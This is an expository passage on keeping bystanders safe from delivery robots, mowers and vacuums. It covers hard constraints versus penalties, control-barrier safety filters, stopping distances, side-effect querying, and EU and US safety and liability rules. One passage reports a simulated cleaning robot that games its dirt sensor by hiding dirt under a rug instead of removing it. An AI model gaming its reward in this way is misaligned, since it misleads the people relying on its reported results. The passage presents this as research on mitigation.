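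*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues that a robot should first rule out actions that would harm the affected party beyond an acceptable limit, then choose among the rest according to its own objective. Someone still has to decide who is protected and how much harm is acceptable, but the robot could not then exceed that limit to save time or fuel.

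## Do hard constraints work better?

A constraint is a limit that a robot must respect no matter how much task reward it loses. The designer rules out every plan that does too much harm, and the robot chooses the most rewarding plan that remains. If harm is only penalized, a large enough saving in time or battery can outweigh any amount of it.

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constraints as the standard way to write safety requirements for systems that learn by trial and error. They use a constrained Markov decision process, which gives each action a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for touching a pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The robot's problem is then to

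maximize expected task reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the limit the designer sets. A robot can have several costs, each with its own limit.

### λ as the price of a limit

Suppose a delivery robot that passes pedestrians at v metres per second completes 4v − v² deliveries an hour and touches someone v² times a month. In these invented formulas, driving faster is more dangerous and, up to 2 metres per second, more productive. With a limit of one contact a month, the best speed is 1 metre per second, which gives 3 deliveries an hour. A penalty can produce the same result. The robot then maximizes

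4v − v² − λv²

and its best speed is 2/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 also gives 1 metre per second.

At that point, λ is the rate at which deliveries increase as the limit is loosened. Allowing another tenth of a contact a month would add about a tenth of a delivery an hour. Mathematicians call this rate a Lagrange multiplier, and Lindner and colleagues describe λ as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint.

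The right penalty weight λ changes when the business changes. If better routes double the deliveries at every speed, a robot with λ = 1 increases its speed to 1.33 metres per second and touches people 1.78 times a month. A robot with the hard limit stays at 1 metre per second and one contact a month, and still makes twice as many deliveries as before.

Sometimes no price reproduces the limit. Suppose a mower has three possible settings for the season:

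| Setting | Task reward | Animals hit | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mow slowly | 4 | 1 | 4 − λ |
| Mow fast | 10 | 2 | 10 − 2λ |

If the limit is one animal and the mower keeps one setting all season, it mows slowly. No penalty λ gives that result, because slow mowing beats staying in the dock only when λ is below 4, and beats fast mowing only when λ is above 6. Instead, the mower runs fast at any λ below 5 and stays in the dock at any λ above 5. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that this can happen when the trade-off between task and harm is not convex, which here means that slow mowing earns less than an even mix of fast mowing and staying in the dock.

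The same mix can get around a limit on average harm. A mower that ran fast on half the days and stayed in its dock on the others would earn 5 and hit one animal on average, which meets the limit and earns more than mowing slowly. But an animal that crossed the lawn on a fast day would face twice the danger it would face from a slow mower. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a robot sometimes has to mix actions at random to meet a limit on average harm exactly.

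A designer can close the loophole by limiting harm on each day or in each state instead of on average. Ray and colleagues also describe limits on the probability that total harm exceeds a threshold and on the average harm in the worst runs.

A small simulation shows how a cap on each run differs from a penalty. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a cleaning robot whose sensor couldn't tell removed dirt from dirt under a rug. When trained on the sensor's score alone, the robot covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for ending a run with dirt still on board. The new policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, but it ended the run with a third patch on board, so one forbidden event still occurred.

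Osei proved that in this small world the sensor's score always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of forbidden events. Capping those events at K per run would therefore guarantee that the score never exceeds the dirt delivered by more than K. Software could enforce the cap by ending the run or disabling the forbidden action. Osei did not test the capped version, and the guarantee covers only the two behaviours on the list, so it would not protect a cat in the same room.

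### Limits that an inspector can check

Suppose a delivery robot must travel no faster than 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person. A city inspector can check this on the pavement with a tape measure and a stopwatch, but nobody can check there whether λ is 1.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit makes a company accountable, because the claim that a system meets it is either true or false. Raising the limit visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight relaxes it in a way that can look like routine tuning.

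A limit also saves some trial and error. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer can't calculate the right penalty weight from the desired level of safety before training. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which engineers wanted to remove half the connections in a neural network. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, but a constrained method can reach the target in one. That method adjusts the weight during training, much like the adaptive λ described earlier.

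These advantages depend on the robot meeting the limit in use. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a system can break a constraint on new data even after satisfying it on the training data. As with AUP, a robot can also do harm while it is learning.

### Limits that need only a clock or a map

The simplest constraints are based on a time or a place. A night lockout on a mower needs a clock, and a no-go zone around a dog's bed needs a map and an accurate position for the robot. Serve's slower speeds near Chicago bus shelters are also based on place.

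These limits protect any person or animal there, including a newt that no designer thought about. They also slow the robot when nobody is there, so the delay depends on how much of the route they cover. A robot that normally travels at 2.24 metres per second (5 miles per hour) takes about 7 and a half minutes to cover a kilometre. A cap of 1 metre per second would add more than 9 minutes if it applied to the whole kilometre, or 55 seconds if it applied only to 100 metres outside a school.

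A speed cap that applies only near people costs less time still, but it depends on detecting them.

### Checking each movement before the robot makes it

A run-time filter sits between the robot's navigation software and its motors. It passes on each movement command unchanged if the command is safe, and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe one. Engineers can add a filter without knowing how the navigation software works.

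Many filters use a control barrier function, which Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, define with the usual conditions. The function, h, is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. In its simplest form, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number the engineer picks. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

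Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a person who is standing still, and it is driving straight towards them. If D is the distance between them in metres, then h = D − 0.5, and h falls at the robot's speed, v. The rule becomes v ≤ α × (D − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 2 metres per second when the person is 2.5 metres away, 1 metre per second at 1.5 metres, and 0.2 metres per second at 0.7 metres. If the navigation software proposes 1.5 metres per second when the person is 1.5 metres away, the filter cuts the speed to 1 metre per second.

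If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the distance shrinks at v + 1 and the rule becomes v ≤ D − 1.5. Once the person is closer than 1.5 metres, the highest permitted speed is negative, so the robot must back away. If a wall is behind it, no possible command satisfies the rule.

Derajić and colleagues handled such conflicts by letting the filter relax the limit when necessary, so that it could always produce a command. This is sensible, but it means the constraint is not absolute when a person is closest.

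The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Derajić and colleagues use a stricter definition of safety, under which a situation is safe only if the robot could stay within its limits from then on by following some sequence of commands it can carry out. They trained a neural network to estimate whether a situation is safe, because exact calculation is too slow for most robots.

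### Trials with people in the way

Derajić and colleagues recorded no collisions in ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately cut across a wheeled robot's path. Ten trials are too few to establish a low accident rate, since a filter that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. Sometimes h dipped slightly below zero because the wheels slipped and the sensor data arrived late. The researchers had trained the filter as if the robot and the pedestrians were a few centimetres wider than they were, and this margin was enough to compensate for the error.

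In a larger trial, described in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested robots with three kinds of navigation software in three locations. They ran each combination ten times with a filter and ten times without. The table shows the totals.

| Outcome | Without the filter (90 trials) | With the filter (90 trials) |
|---|---|---|
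| Reached the goal | 37 | 62 |
| Hit a person | 29 | 10 |
| Hit a fixed obstacle | 22 | 9 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 9 |

The filter prevented about two-thirds of the collisions with people, and the robot reached its goal more often. The robot also ran out of time more often, because the filter slowed it down in crowded areas.

This filter used an ordinary camera, and Yoo and colleagues trained it in a realistic simulation to copy a second filter that had the exact positions of obstacles. A learned copy has no mathematical guarantee, and ten collisions in 90 trials would be far too many on a public pavement. They also trained a separate filter for each location, and the only moving obstacles were people, so the trials don't show how it would perform on an unfamiliar street or around a dog.

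People who leave the camera's view are a particular problem because the filter has to estimate where they have gone. Yoo and colleagues added a safety margin to allow for changes in walking speed and direction. In simulation, the robot hit a person in 10.8% of trials with the margin and 15.3% without it, but ran out of time in 12.1% with the margin and 9.2% without it.

Even a filter with an exact formula has limits. *Can I join you?* (2026) describes one such filter, for groups of humanoid robots, as "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior". The filter updates at fixed intervals, and the robot can't accelerate or brake harder than its motors allow.

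### When detection comes too late

A rule to stop for people works only if the robot detects them far enough away. Suppose a delivery robot is travelling at 2.24 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

2.24 × 0.3 + 2.24² / (2 × 2) = 0.67 + 1.25 = 1.93 metres

The table shows what happens when the robot detects a child standing still at different distances.

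| Distance at detection | Speed on reaching the child | Highest speed from which the robot could have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | Stops in time | 2.29 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.31 m/s | 1.92 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.93 m/s | 1.49 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 2.24 m/s | 0.94 m/s |

If the robot detects the child from 1 metre away, it obeys the rule and still hits the child at 86% of its original speed, well above the crash-test model's skull-fracture threshold of 1.41 metres per second. At half a metre, it hits the child before it starts to brake. If the child is running towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the robot must detect the child from about 4.1 metres away to stop before they collide.

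The last column suggests a better constraint. A designer can require the robot to always move slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, rather than requiring it to stop when it detects someone. Near a parked van that hides everything more than 1 metre ahead, the speed limit would be 1.49 metres per second. The robot would have to slow down before any child appeared, so it wouldn't need to detect the child early, but its software would need to recognize that the van blocks its view.

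A mower that detects animals only by touch has no room to stop before it hits one. With the same reaction time and braking, a mower moving at half a metre per second would travel another 21 centimetres after contact. Its blades would cross the 15-centimetre gap in the earlier example, so a software constraint against cutting animals would still fail.

Better sensors can increase the distance. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is working on an ultrasonic sensor for delivery robots that can detect clear glass because sound doesn't pass through it, according to an article that GRASP Lab republished.

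### A list of what the robot may change

Constraints can also omit a bystander altogether, because a designer who forgot hedgehogs when writing the reward function can forget them again when writing the constraints. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what a robot should do.

Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human feedback, just as they can learn rewards. They also expect a constraint to transfer between tasks more easily than a reward, since a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. This helps a company that makes vacuums, mowers and delivery robots, because it could write one rule for all three, but a rule about humans doesn't cover animals such as hedgehogs.

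Reversing the default would avoid some omissions. In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, proposed a robot that may change only what its user has explicitly permitted. The designer describes the surroundings as a set of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The software then sorts them into three groups:

- **Free:** the robot may change these features. Its own position is one.
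- **Locked:** the robot must never change these, such as a priceless vase that has to stay upright.
- **Unknown:** the robot has no information about whether the user would mind.

The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. It looks for the most rewarding plan in which no locked or unknown feature ever changes. Zhang and colleagues mention possible side effects such as scaring the cat or leaving a door open so that the cat can get out.

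A robot that is unsure about many features could be very inefficient, and asking about all of them would exhaust the user's patience. The method narrows the list to features that at least one optimal plan would change, then picks one question about a limited number of them.

Suppose a vacuum can reach the kitchen by a safe route in 12 minutes, through a closed study door in 7, or across the rug where the cat is sleeping in 5. It may ask the owner about the door or the cat, but not both. If it asks about the cat, the worst case is that the owner says no but would have allowed the door, so the trip takes 12 minutes instead of 7. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the owner says no but would have allowed the rug, so the trip takes 12 minutes instead of 5. The method chooses the question with the smaller worst-case loss, so the vacuum asks about the cat.

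The method aims to avoid changes that would unpleasantly surprise the user, not the cat, so the vacuum will wake the cat if the owner says yes. An owner who doesn't mind what happens to hedgehogs could remove the constraint protecting them in the same way.

Sometimes a robot starts without a plan known to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) looks for the fewest questions that will either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. In one example, the robot must change feature 1 and also either feature 2 or feature 3. The chance that the user allows the change is 50% for feature 1 and 60% for each of the others. Asking first about the features the user is most likely to let the robot change takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about feature 1 takes 1.7, because if the user refuses, no safe plan exists and the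 robot can stop asking.

This version also requires the robot to reach its goal, because otherwise it could satisfy every constraint by staying in the dock. If no plan can reach the goal safely, the robot tells the user. That would be the right result for a mower when an unidentified animal is in the only gap between two flower beds.

Living bystanders fit this framework badly. It assumes that features stay the same unless the robot changes them, which is true of a carpet, but a cat moves on its own. If the cat's position is locked, the cat can break the constraint by getting up. A robot that tried to prevent this might shut the cat in, much as the simulated robot described earlier took the sushi off the belt. A designer could instead lock a feature such as "the robot has touched the cat", but the software would then need to predict how the cat will move.

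The framework also requires a complete list of features. "Unknown" means a listed feature whose status is unclear. A hedgehog that isn't on the list is neither locked nor unknown, so the robot has no reason to ask about it.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes two remedies for robots that have no information about their side effects. The robot can learn from a user's feedback, or someone can change the surroundings so the side effect no longer occurs. Shutting the cat in another room before the vacuum starts is an example of the second, and it works with any vacuum.

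### When stopping is the wrong response

Under a rule that limits only the robot's speed, standing still counts as safe wherever the robot is. The West Hollywood collision showed that stopping can be dangerous. The robot on the Pittsburgh curb ramp could have obeyed any speed limit while it blocked the way out of the road.

A designer can add constraints on where the robot stops, such as forbidding it to stop on a curb ramp or where less than 90 centimetres of free pavement would remain beside it. These can conflict with the stop rule. If a person comes within a metre while the robot is on a ramp, the stop rule requires it to halt, but the ramp constraint requires it to leave. The designer has to decide in advance which rule to relax, for example by letting the robot creep off the ramp at 0.2 metres per second. The robot then needs sensors covering the direction it moves in, to avoid an injury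 like the one alleged in Tempe.

It would be better to prevent the conflict. Derajić and colleagues' definition of safety requires the robot always to have a safe sequence of commands. A designer could extend it so that the robot must also always be able to reach a stopping place where it blocks nobody. The robot would then wait beside the ramp until it could cross in one go. This needs a map of ramps and a prediction of the traffic signal, but the robot wouldn't have to recognize a wheelchair.

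### The robot and the baby goat

At a Fortune conference, Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun described how a delivery robot froze in front of a pet baby goat during a deployment in Los Angeles. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares* that the robot could identify human pedestrians, but the goat was a "long tail problem", meaning a case too rare for the training data to have covered.

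Freezing protected the goat as long as the goat stayed clear of the robot. It is a reasonable default for a slow machine and required no rule about goats. But the stopped robot was also in the way of anyone using the pavement. This is one story from a talk meant to entertain, so we can't tell from it how often Serve's robots freeze or for how long.

A robot can avoid bumping into a goat without identifying it. *Point Cloud-Based Control Barrier Functions for Model Predictive Control in Safety-Critical Navigation* (2025) describes a filter that works directly from the points a depth camera measures on nearby surfaces. In an indoor test, a small robot avoided obstacles of various shapes and sizes, including a pedestrian walking at about 1.2 metres per second. The robot's top speed was only 0.3 metres per second, which made stopping easy.

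Identifying an animal helps mainly with predicting what it will do next. If the software assumes that an unfamiliar animal might run at 3 metres per second in any direction, then within one second the goat could be anywhere in a circle 6 metres across, which is wider than most pavements. A filter that kept the robot out of that circle would leave it no way past. This may not be why Serve's robot froze, but it shows how a cautious rule can stop a robot in front of a calm animal.

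A designer can estimate the downside of treating every unknown object as a protected animal. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and meets 20 objects per kilometre that it can't identify, most of them bags, boxes and fallen branches.

| Response to each unknown object | Extra time per kilometre | Longer journey |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for 30 seconds while a remote operator looks | 10 minutes | 90% |
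| Pass at 0.5 m/s for 4 metres | 1 minute 47 seconds | 16% |

Stopping also leaves the robot standing on the pavement for ten minutes of every kilometre, where it may block someone else. Slowing down delays it much less, and at half a metre per second the robot can stop within 21 centimetres if the object turns out to be alive. A sensible rule is therefore to slow down and keep a wide gap for anything unfamiliar, and to stop only when there isn't room to pass.

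Recognition matters more for a mower, which can't slow down for every thick tuft of grass.

### Can AI models recognize hazards that nobody listed?

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could help robots recognize animals that their designers never considered. Several recent systems connect these models, or plain-language instructions, to safety filters.

*From Words to Safety* (2025) presents a navigation system that uses a set of templates to turn spoken or written instructions into constraints. A vision module finds the objects an instruction mentions, and a filter keeps the robot within the limit. An owner could tell the robot to stay a metre away from the tortoise, then read the resulting rule to check it. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on real hardware. It makes rules easier to add, but someone still has to realise that the tortoise needs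 one.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter trained to follow limits stated in ordinary language while a robot moved objects, wiped a table and stacked blocks. The filter reduced violations, but its training transferred only partly to new limits. A filter trained to keep away from dogs and cats might therefore follow an instruction about goats less reliably.

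*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model has a larger role. A vision-language model receives an instruction and an image with depth information, and first decides whether to reject the task because it could cause irreversible harm. If it accepts the task, it identifies pairs of objects that could be dangerous together. Other software turns these pairs into three-dimensional danger zones and steers the robot's movements around them.

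Sosa Guzmán and colleagues tested their system in simulation and the real world on preventable hazards, tasks it should reject and safe versions of similar tasks. The safe versions matter because a system that rejected everything would pass the other tests but be useless. Nobody has to list the hazards in advance, and a robot would need that flexibility to deal with an unexpected hedgehog or goat. But the system is for robots that handle objects, and success there doesn't show how often it would recognize a half-hidden animal outdoors. CORE, described earlier, still misread some scenes.

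A useful test for mowers would report how many animals the model misses, by species, size, posture and light, and how many false alarms it raises. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and the model wrongly detects an animal in 0.1% of them, the mower would stop about every 100 seconds. Requiring three detections in a row would remove most of these stops if the errors were independent, but would delay a correct stop by 0.2 seconds.

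Speed also matters, because the robot keeps moving while it processes images. Yoo and colleagues' filter takes 9.2 milliseconds to process its images, during which a delivery robot travelling at 2.24 metres per second moves about 2 centimetres. If a large vision-language model took one second, the robot would move 2.24 metres. A designer could use a fast filter to keep the robot from hitting anything solid and a slower model to identify which objects need more room.

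A mower would have to use the slower model for the first decision, because grass and hedgehogs both count as obstacles. At half a metre per second, with one second for recognition and the same braking as before, the mower would need to detect the hedgehog from 56 centimetres away. That is a short distance for a camera in daylight, but detection is harder at dusk or when the hedgehog is in long grass.

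## Do safety standards and laws count these bystanders?

A robot mower can protect a child's foot even if its software cannot represent one. A designer can pass the European model-foot test described earlier by setting the blades further in or making the bumper more sensitive. The test makes protecting the foot part of the mower's specification, even though no reward or cost function refers to it.

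Laws usually state a broad requirement, such as safe design, and leave the tests to technical standards. In the European Union, a product that conforms to a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft standard for service robots. This gives makers a strong reason to design for the tests in a standard, and much less reason to consider bystanders the standard leaves out.

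### Domestic animals "where appropriate"

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. These include servant robots that move around a home, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) sets out the scope, which is mainly hazards to humans but includes domestic animals or property "where appropriate". The standard groups animals and property as "safety-related objects".

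This gives the maker of a servant robot a reason to consider the family cat. But "where appropriate" leaves room to decide that a particular robot needs no such protection. Grouping cats with vases also overlooks that a cat, unlike a vase, may dart under a wheel or suffer a fright that leaves no mark. Wildlife is outside the scope, since a wild hedgehog is neither a domestic animal nor anyone's property.

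When ISO published the standard, it warned that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognized limits for pain or injury in collisions, even for people. A designer would have had less guidance still on how much force a cat's tail can safely take.

ISO is preparing a replacement that covers service robots in homes and businesses. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics* still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase. The German summary of the 2024 draft limits the scope mainly to the safety of persons and doesn't mention domestic animals. The final text may differ, and its detailed chapters could still cover animals, so it is too early to conclude that ISO has dropped them.

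The change may have little effect on the robots most likely to meet a pet or a hedgehog, because the 2024 draft excludes cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards, as well as self-driving cargo carriers.

A mower that passes the model-foot test may still be dangerous to a hedgehog. Suppose the housing moves at 10 newtons, half the maximum push in the test, and this stops the blades. An 800-gram hedgehog on grass with a friction coefficient of 0.5 starts to slide at

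0.5 × 0.8 × 9.8 = 3.9 newtons

so the mower could pass with the foot and still push the hedgehog along or ride over it. No standard covered harm to vertebrates in 2025, but the hedgehog dummy now in development could make one possible.

### What the EU's machinery law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace its 2006 machinery directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation aims to protect people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals and property, as well as the environment "where applicable". Under its preamble, domestic animals include farm animals.

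The regulation's detailed requirements focus on people. It defines a "danger zone" as an area in which a person's health or safety is at risk, and an "exposed person" as anyone in that area. These definitions cover a visiting toddler as fully as the mower's owner. A cat alone beside the mower is not in a danger zone by this definition. An owner could still argue that the maker should have considered the cat, because the regulation's general aim includes domestic animals.

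A wild hedgehog has less protection. The regulation's environmental protection requirements cover only equipment for applying pesticides and other plant protection products, so a mower that only cuts grass does not have to meet them.

The focus on people also affects how authorities check protective technology. The regulation lists devices that detect people among the products that need specific conformity checks. A camera that detects only hedgehogs would not qualify as a "safety component", because the definition covers parts whose failure endangers people. When the European Commission decides which kinds of machine need stricter checks, it must consider how severely a person could be hurt and how many people are at risk, so the 70 hedgehog injuries that the Schwandorf rescue station attributed to mowers would not count under either criterion.

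Robot vacuums mostly fall outside the regulation. It excludes household appliances covered by the EU's directives on low-voltage equipment or radio equipment, and the radio directive covers appliances with Wi-Fi. Both directives protect domestic animals, so a cat still has some legal protection from a robot vacuum.

For machines within its scope, the regulation requires makers to first try to design out hazards, then add guards or other protective measures, and only then warn users about the danger that remains. If a maker can build a bumper that a child's arm would trigger, it therefore cannot warn users to supervise children instead.

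The regulation also requires an emergency stop to work "without creating additional risks". The West Hollywood robot created a risk by stopping in front of a mobility scooter. The rule covers stop devices that a person activates, but a standard for delivery robots could apply the same condition to automatic stops.

The Machinery Regulation will later include more detailed rules on AI. EUROGIP explains that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include, for example, vision systems that detect humans.

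### How liability law treats an injured pet

Safety rules apply before a product goes on sale, and liability law determines who pays if it causes harm. A new EU product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Robots already in homes and gardens remain under the older rules.

The text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) entitles any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product to compensation. A pedestrian hit by a defective delivery robot can therefore claim without having bought or used it. The damage can be death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological harm, or harm to property or data.

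The directive's articles on compensation don't mention animals. If a robot injures a cat, the obvious route is for the cat's owner to claim for damage to property. National law determines whether a pet counts as property and how much the owner receives. Under Germany's civil code, for example, animals are not things, but the rules for things generally apply to them. Vet bills can also count as reasonable under the code even when they far exceed the animal's market value.

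The new directive removes the €500 minimum for property damage. Under the old directive, that minimum could exclude an owner's claim for a minor injury to an ordinary cat. Compensation for the owner's grief still depends on national law.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a farmer could not use it to claim for an injured sheepdog that only works. According to its preamble, property with both professional and private uses qualifies, so the farmer might succeed if the dog were also the family pet.

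### Proving that the robot was defective

The owner must also show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts have to consider how the maker presented the product, so they could expect more safety from a vacuum advertised as safe around pets than from one sold without that promise. Under the directive, makers can't avoid liability just by listing possible dangers in the manual.

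However, a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. An owner whose tortoise was cut by a mower that detects obstacles only by touch could not win a claim just by pointing to a newer model with cameras. A safety requirement for tortoises would help the owner much more, because the Council of the European Union's text requires courts to presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A vague duty to protect animals "where appropriate" is harder to use this way than a test with a pass mark.

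Claimants can find it hard to get evidence when the maker holds the robot's video and control logs. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't. The defendant can try to rebut that presumption. Such a rule would help in a dispute like the one in Tempe over why the robot reversed.

The Machinery Regulation requires makers of certain self-learning machines to enable recording of safety decisions and to keep the records for one year so that authorities can inspect them. An injured person has three years to start a liability claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so someone who waits two years could still sue but might not be able to obtain the records.

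### How sidewalk rules differ

US states and cities set very different limits for delivery robots. PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* gives Pennsylvania's limits, and a bill introduced in the Kentucky Legislature (2026) has similar ones. The cities in the table set stricter limits. Boston's figures come from the City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots*, which gives standards for a small trial. Los Angeles's come from the *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* of its transport department (LADOT, 2021), and San Francisco's come from its Public Works Code's *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, as it stood in 2018.

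The last two columns are calculations. The energy is for a robot at both limits, and the stopping distance assumes the reaction time and braking from the earlier example of a child on the pavement.

| Place | Weight limit | Speed limit on pavements | Kinetic energy | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 550 lb (249 kg), without cargo | 12 mph | 3,590 J | 8.8 m |
| Kentucky bill | 500 lb (227 kg), without cargo | 10 mph | 2,270 J | 6.3 m |
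| Boston trial | 150 lb (68 kg), with cargo | About 5 mph | 170 J | 1.9 m |
| Los Angeles | 100 lb (45 kg) | 5 mph | 113 J | 1.9 m |
| San Francisco | None in this part of the code | 3 mph | Not calculable | 0.9 m |

A robot at Pennsylvania's limits has about 32 times the kinetic energy of one at the Los Angeles limits. The Avride robot that bumped into a pedestrian in Philadelphia weighed only 68 kilograms, but a company could legally use a much more dangerous machine there. Of the speed limits in the table, only San Francisco's, 3 miles per hour (1.34 metres per second), is below the crash-test model's threshold for skull fracture in children.

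Pennsylvania's rules treat delivery robots as pedestrians but require them to yield to people on foot and on bicycles. A robot that yields can still block a wheelchair user, because the state allows robots up to 32 inches (81 centimetres) wide. On the 120-centimetre ramp in the earlier example, a robot that wide would leave at most 39 centimetres, which is too little for a wheelchair.

A duty broader than yielding could cover a robot that waits in the wrong place. New Hampshire requires robots to yield to pedestrians and forbids them to "unreasonably interfere" with pedestrians, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*. San Francisco was more specific, and allowed tests only in certain industrial zoning districts, on pavements that had room for disabled people to pass or an effective width of 6 feet (1.8 metres).

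Boston consulted its disability commission and held library workshops where dozens of children moved around real robots and suggested how the robots should communicate. The city used the results in its application process for companies. Its standards call for extra caution near schools and homes for older people. They account for likely bystanders before an accident happens, but the city still has to define "extra caution" in a way an inspector can measure.

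### Reporting harm

The rules also differ in what they require companies to report. San Francisco wanted monthly reports of collisions with people, public complaints and other safety incidents. That would include a complaint about a blocked ramp, even if nobody was hurt. Auburn requires companies to give the police all their video and logs within 24 hours of an incident that injures someone or causes at least $1,000 of property damage. It also requires them to retrieve a robot that is blocking a pavement within an hour of learning about it.

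Such records could help an injured pedestrian's lawsuit. They might also help a dog's owner if the dog counts as property and the loss reaches $1,000, but an incident that only frightened the dog would be unlikely to trigger a report.

People also need to know whom to contact. Pennsylvania Statutes' *Equipment* requires robots to display a company phone number for reporting accidents, violations and insurance claims. The Los Angeles rules added an email address and a Braille sign, which would help a blind pedestrian identify the robot only if it stayed still long enough to touch. Li Gordon-Washington's half-day of phone calls in Philadelphia shows why a number on the robot can't replace a public agency that accepts complaints.

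### Who can act for a wild animal?

A passer-by can complain or sue, and a pet's owner can do so on the pet's behalf, but a hedgehog has no owner to act for it. The EU liability directive's rule on bringing a claim for an injured person covers only humans, so a wildlife charity could not use this rule to represent a hedgehog.

A rescue station that pays to treat injured hedgehogs probably has no claim under the directive either. Under the directive's preamble, purely economic loss does not create liability by itself, and the station does not own the animals. Volunteers and donors therefore bear part of the cost, rather than the owners and makers of the mowers.

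Public authorities have to act instead. Germany's ban on harming protected animals gives them a legal basis, and the night mowing bans show that they can use it without identifying which mower hurt a particular hedgehog. Animals are protected this way only if an authority decides to act, and Munich's officials advised against a city ban.

### The case for and against stricter duties

The main argument for stricter duties is that the people and animals at risk have little influence over what companies sell. A maker that spends money on hedgehog detection may lose customers to a cheaper rival, but a common requirement would apply to both. According to The Robot Report, Toronto councillor Kristyn Wong-Tam proposed a ban on delivery robots in 2021 because they would endanger children, older residents and people with low vision or limited mobility. In San Jose, which is drafting a permit programme,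 one resident asked what the public would get in return for giving companies space on public paths, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*.

Companies can point to some public benefits. A Coco representative quoted by KIRO 7 said the company's route data could show where a few new curb ramps would open a whole area to wheelchair users as well as robots. Boston hopes robots will replace some car deliveries and reduce emissions. Neither benefit requires a robot to weigh 550 pounds or travel at 12 miles per hour among pedestrians. A city could also require companies to share their data as a condition of a permit.

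Cost is a stronger objection. Extra tests are harder to pay for at smaller companies than at large manufacturers, and the European Union says about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized. Slower robots also take longer to travel a kilometre, about 12 and a half minutes at San Francisco's limit compared with 7 and a half at 5 miles per hour. A poor test could even waste money, for example if makers tuned their cameras to recognize one hedgehog dummy and the mowers still missed live young animals.

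National governments may also have limited freedom to require safer designs. The Machinery Regulation forbids EU countries to block the sale of compliant machines for reasons it already covers. The German proposal for a built-in night lockout could therefore lead to a dispute over whether the regulation covers harm to wild animals. A manufacturer could argue that it does, because protecting the environment is one of the regulation's general aims. Germany could reply that the regulation sets no environmental requirements for mowers and so leaves the matter to national law. A ban on mowing at night is less likely to cause such a dispute because it restricts when people use mowers rather than which mowers companies may sell.

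Local authorities in Pennsylvania can prohibit delivery robots only where the robots would be a hazard, and only after consulting the company, according to Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Local regulation* (2020). Without good incident records, a town would find it hard to show that a hazard exists.

Reporting duties are therefore a sensible place to start, because they cost much less than redesigning a machine and would show which other duties are worth the expense. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center lists standard incident procedures among the measures that could reduce risks, but warns that they will work only if enforced consistently. Mower makers could publish how each model performs with adult and young hedgehog dummies before any law sets a pass mark. Buyers could then compare models, and regulators would learn what pass mark is reasonable.
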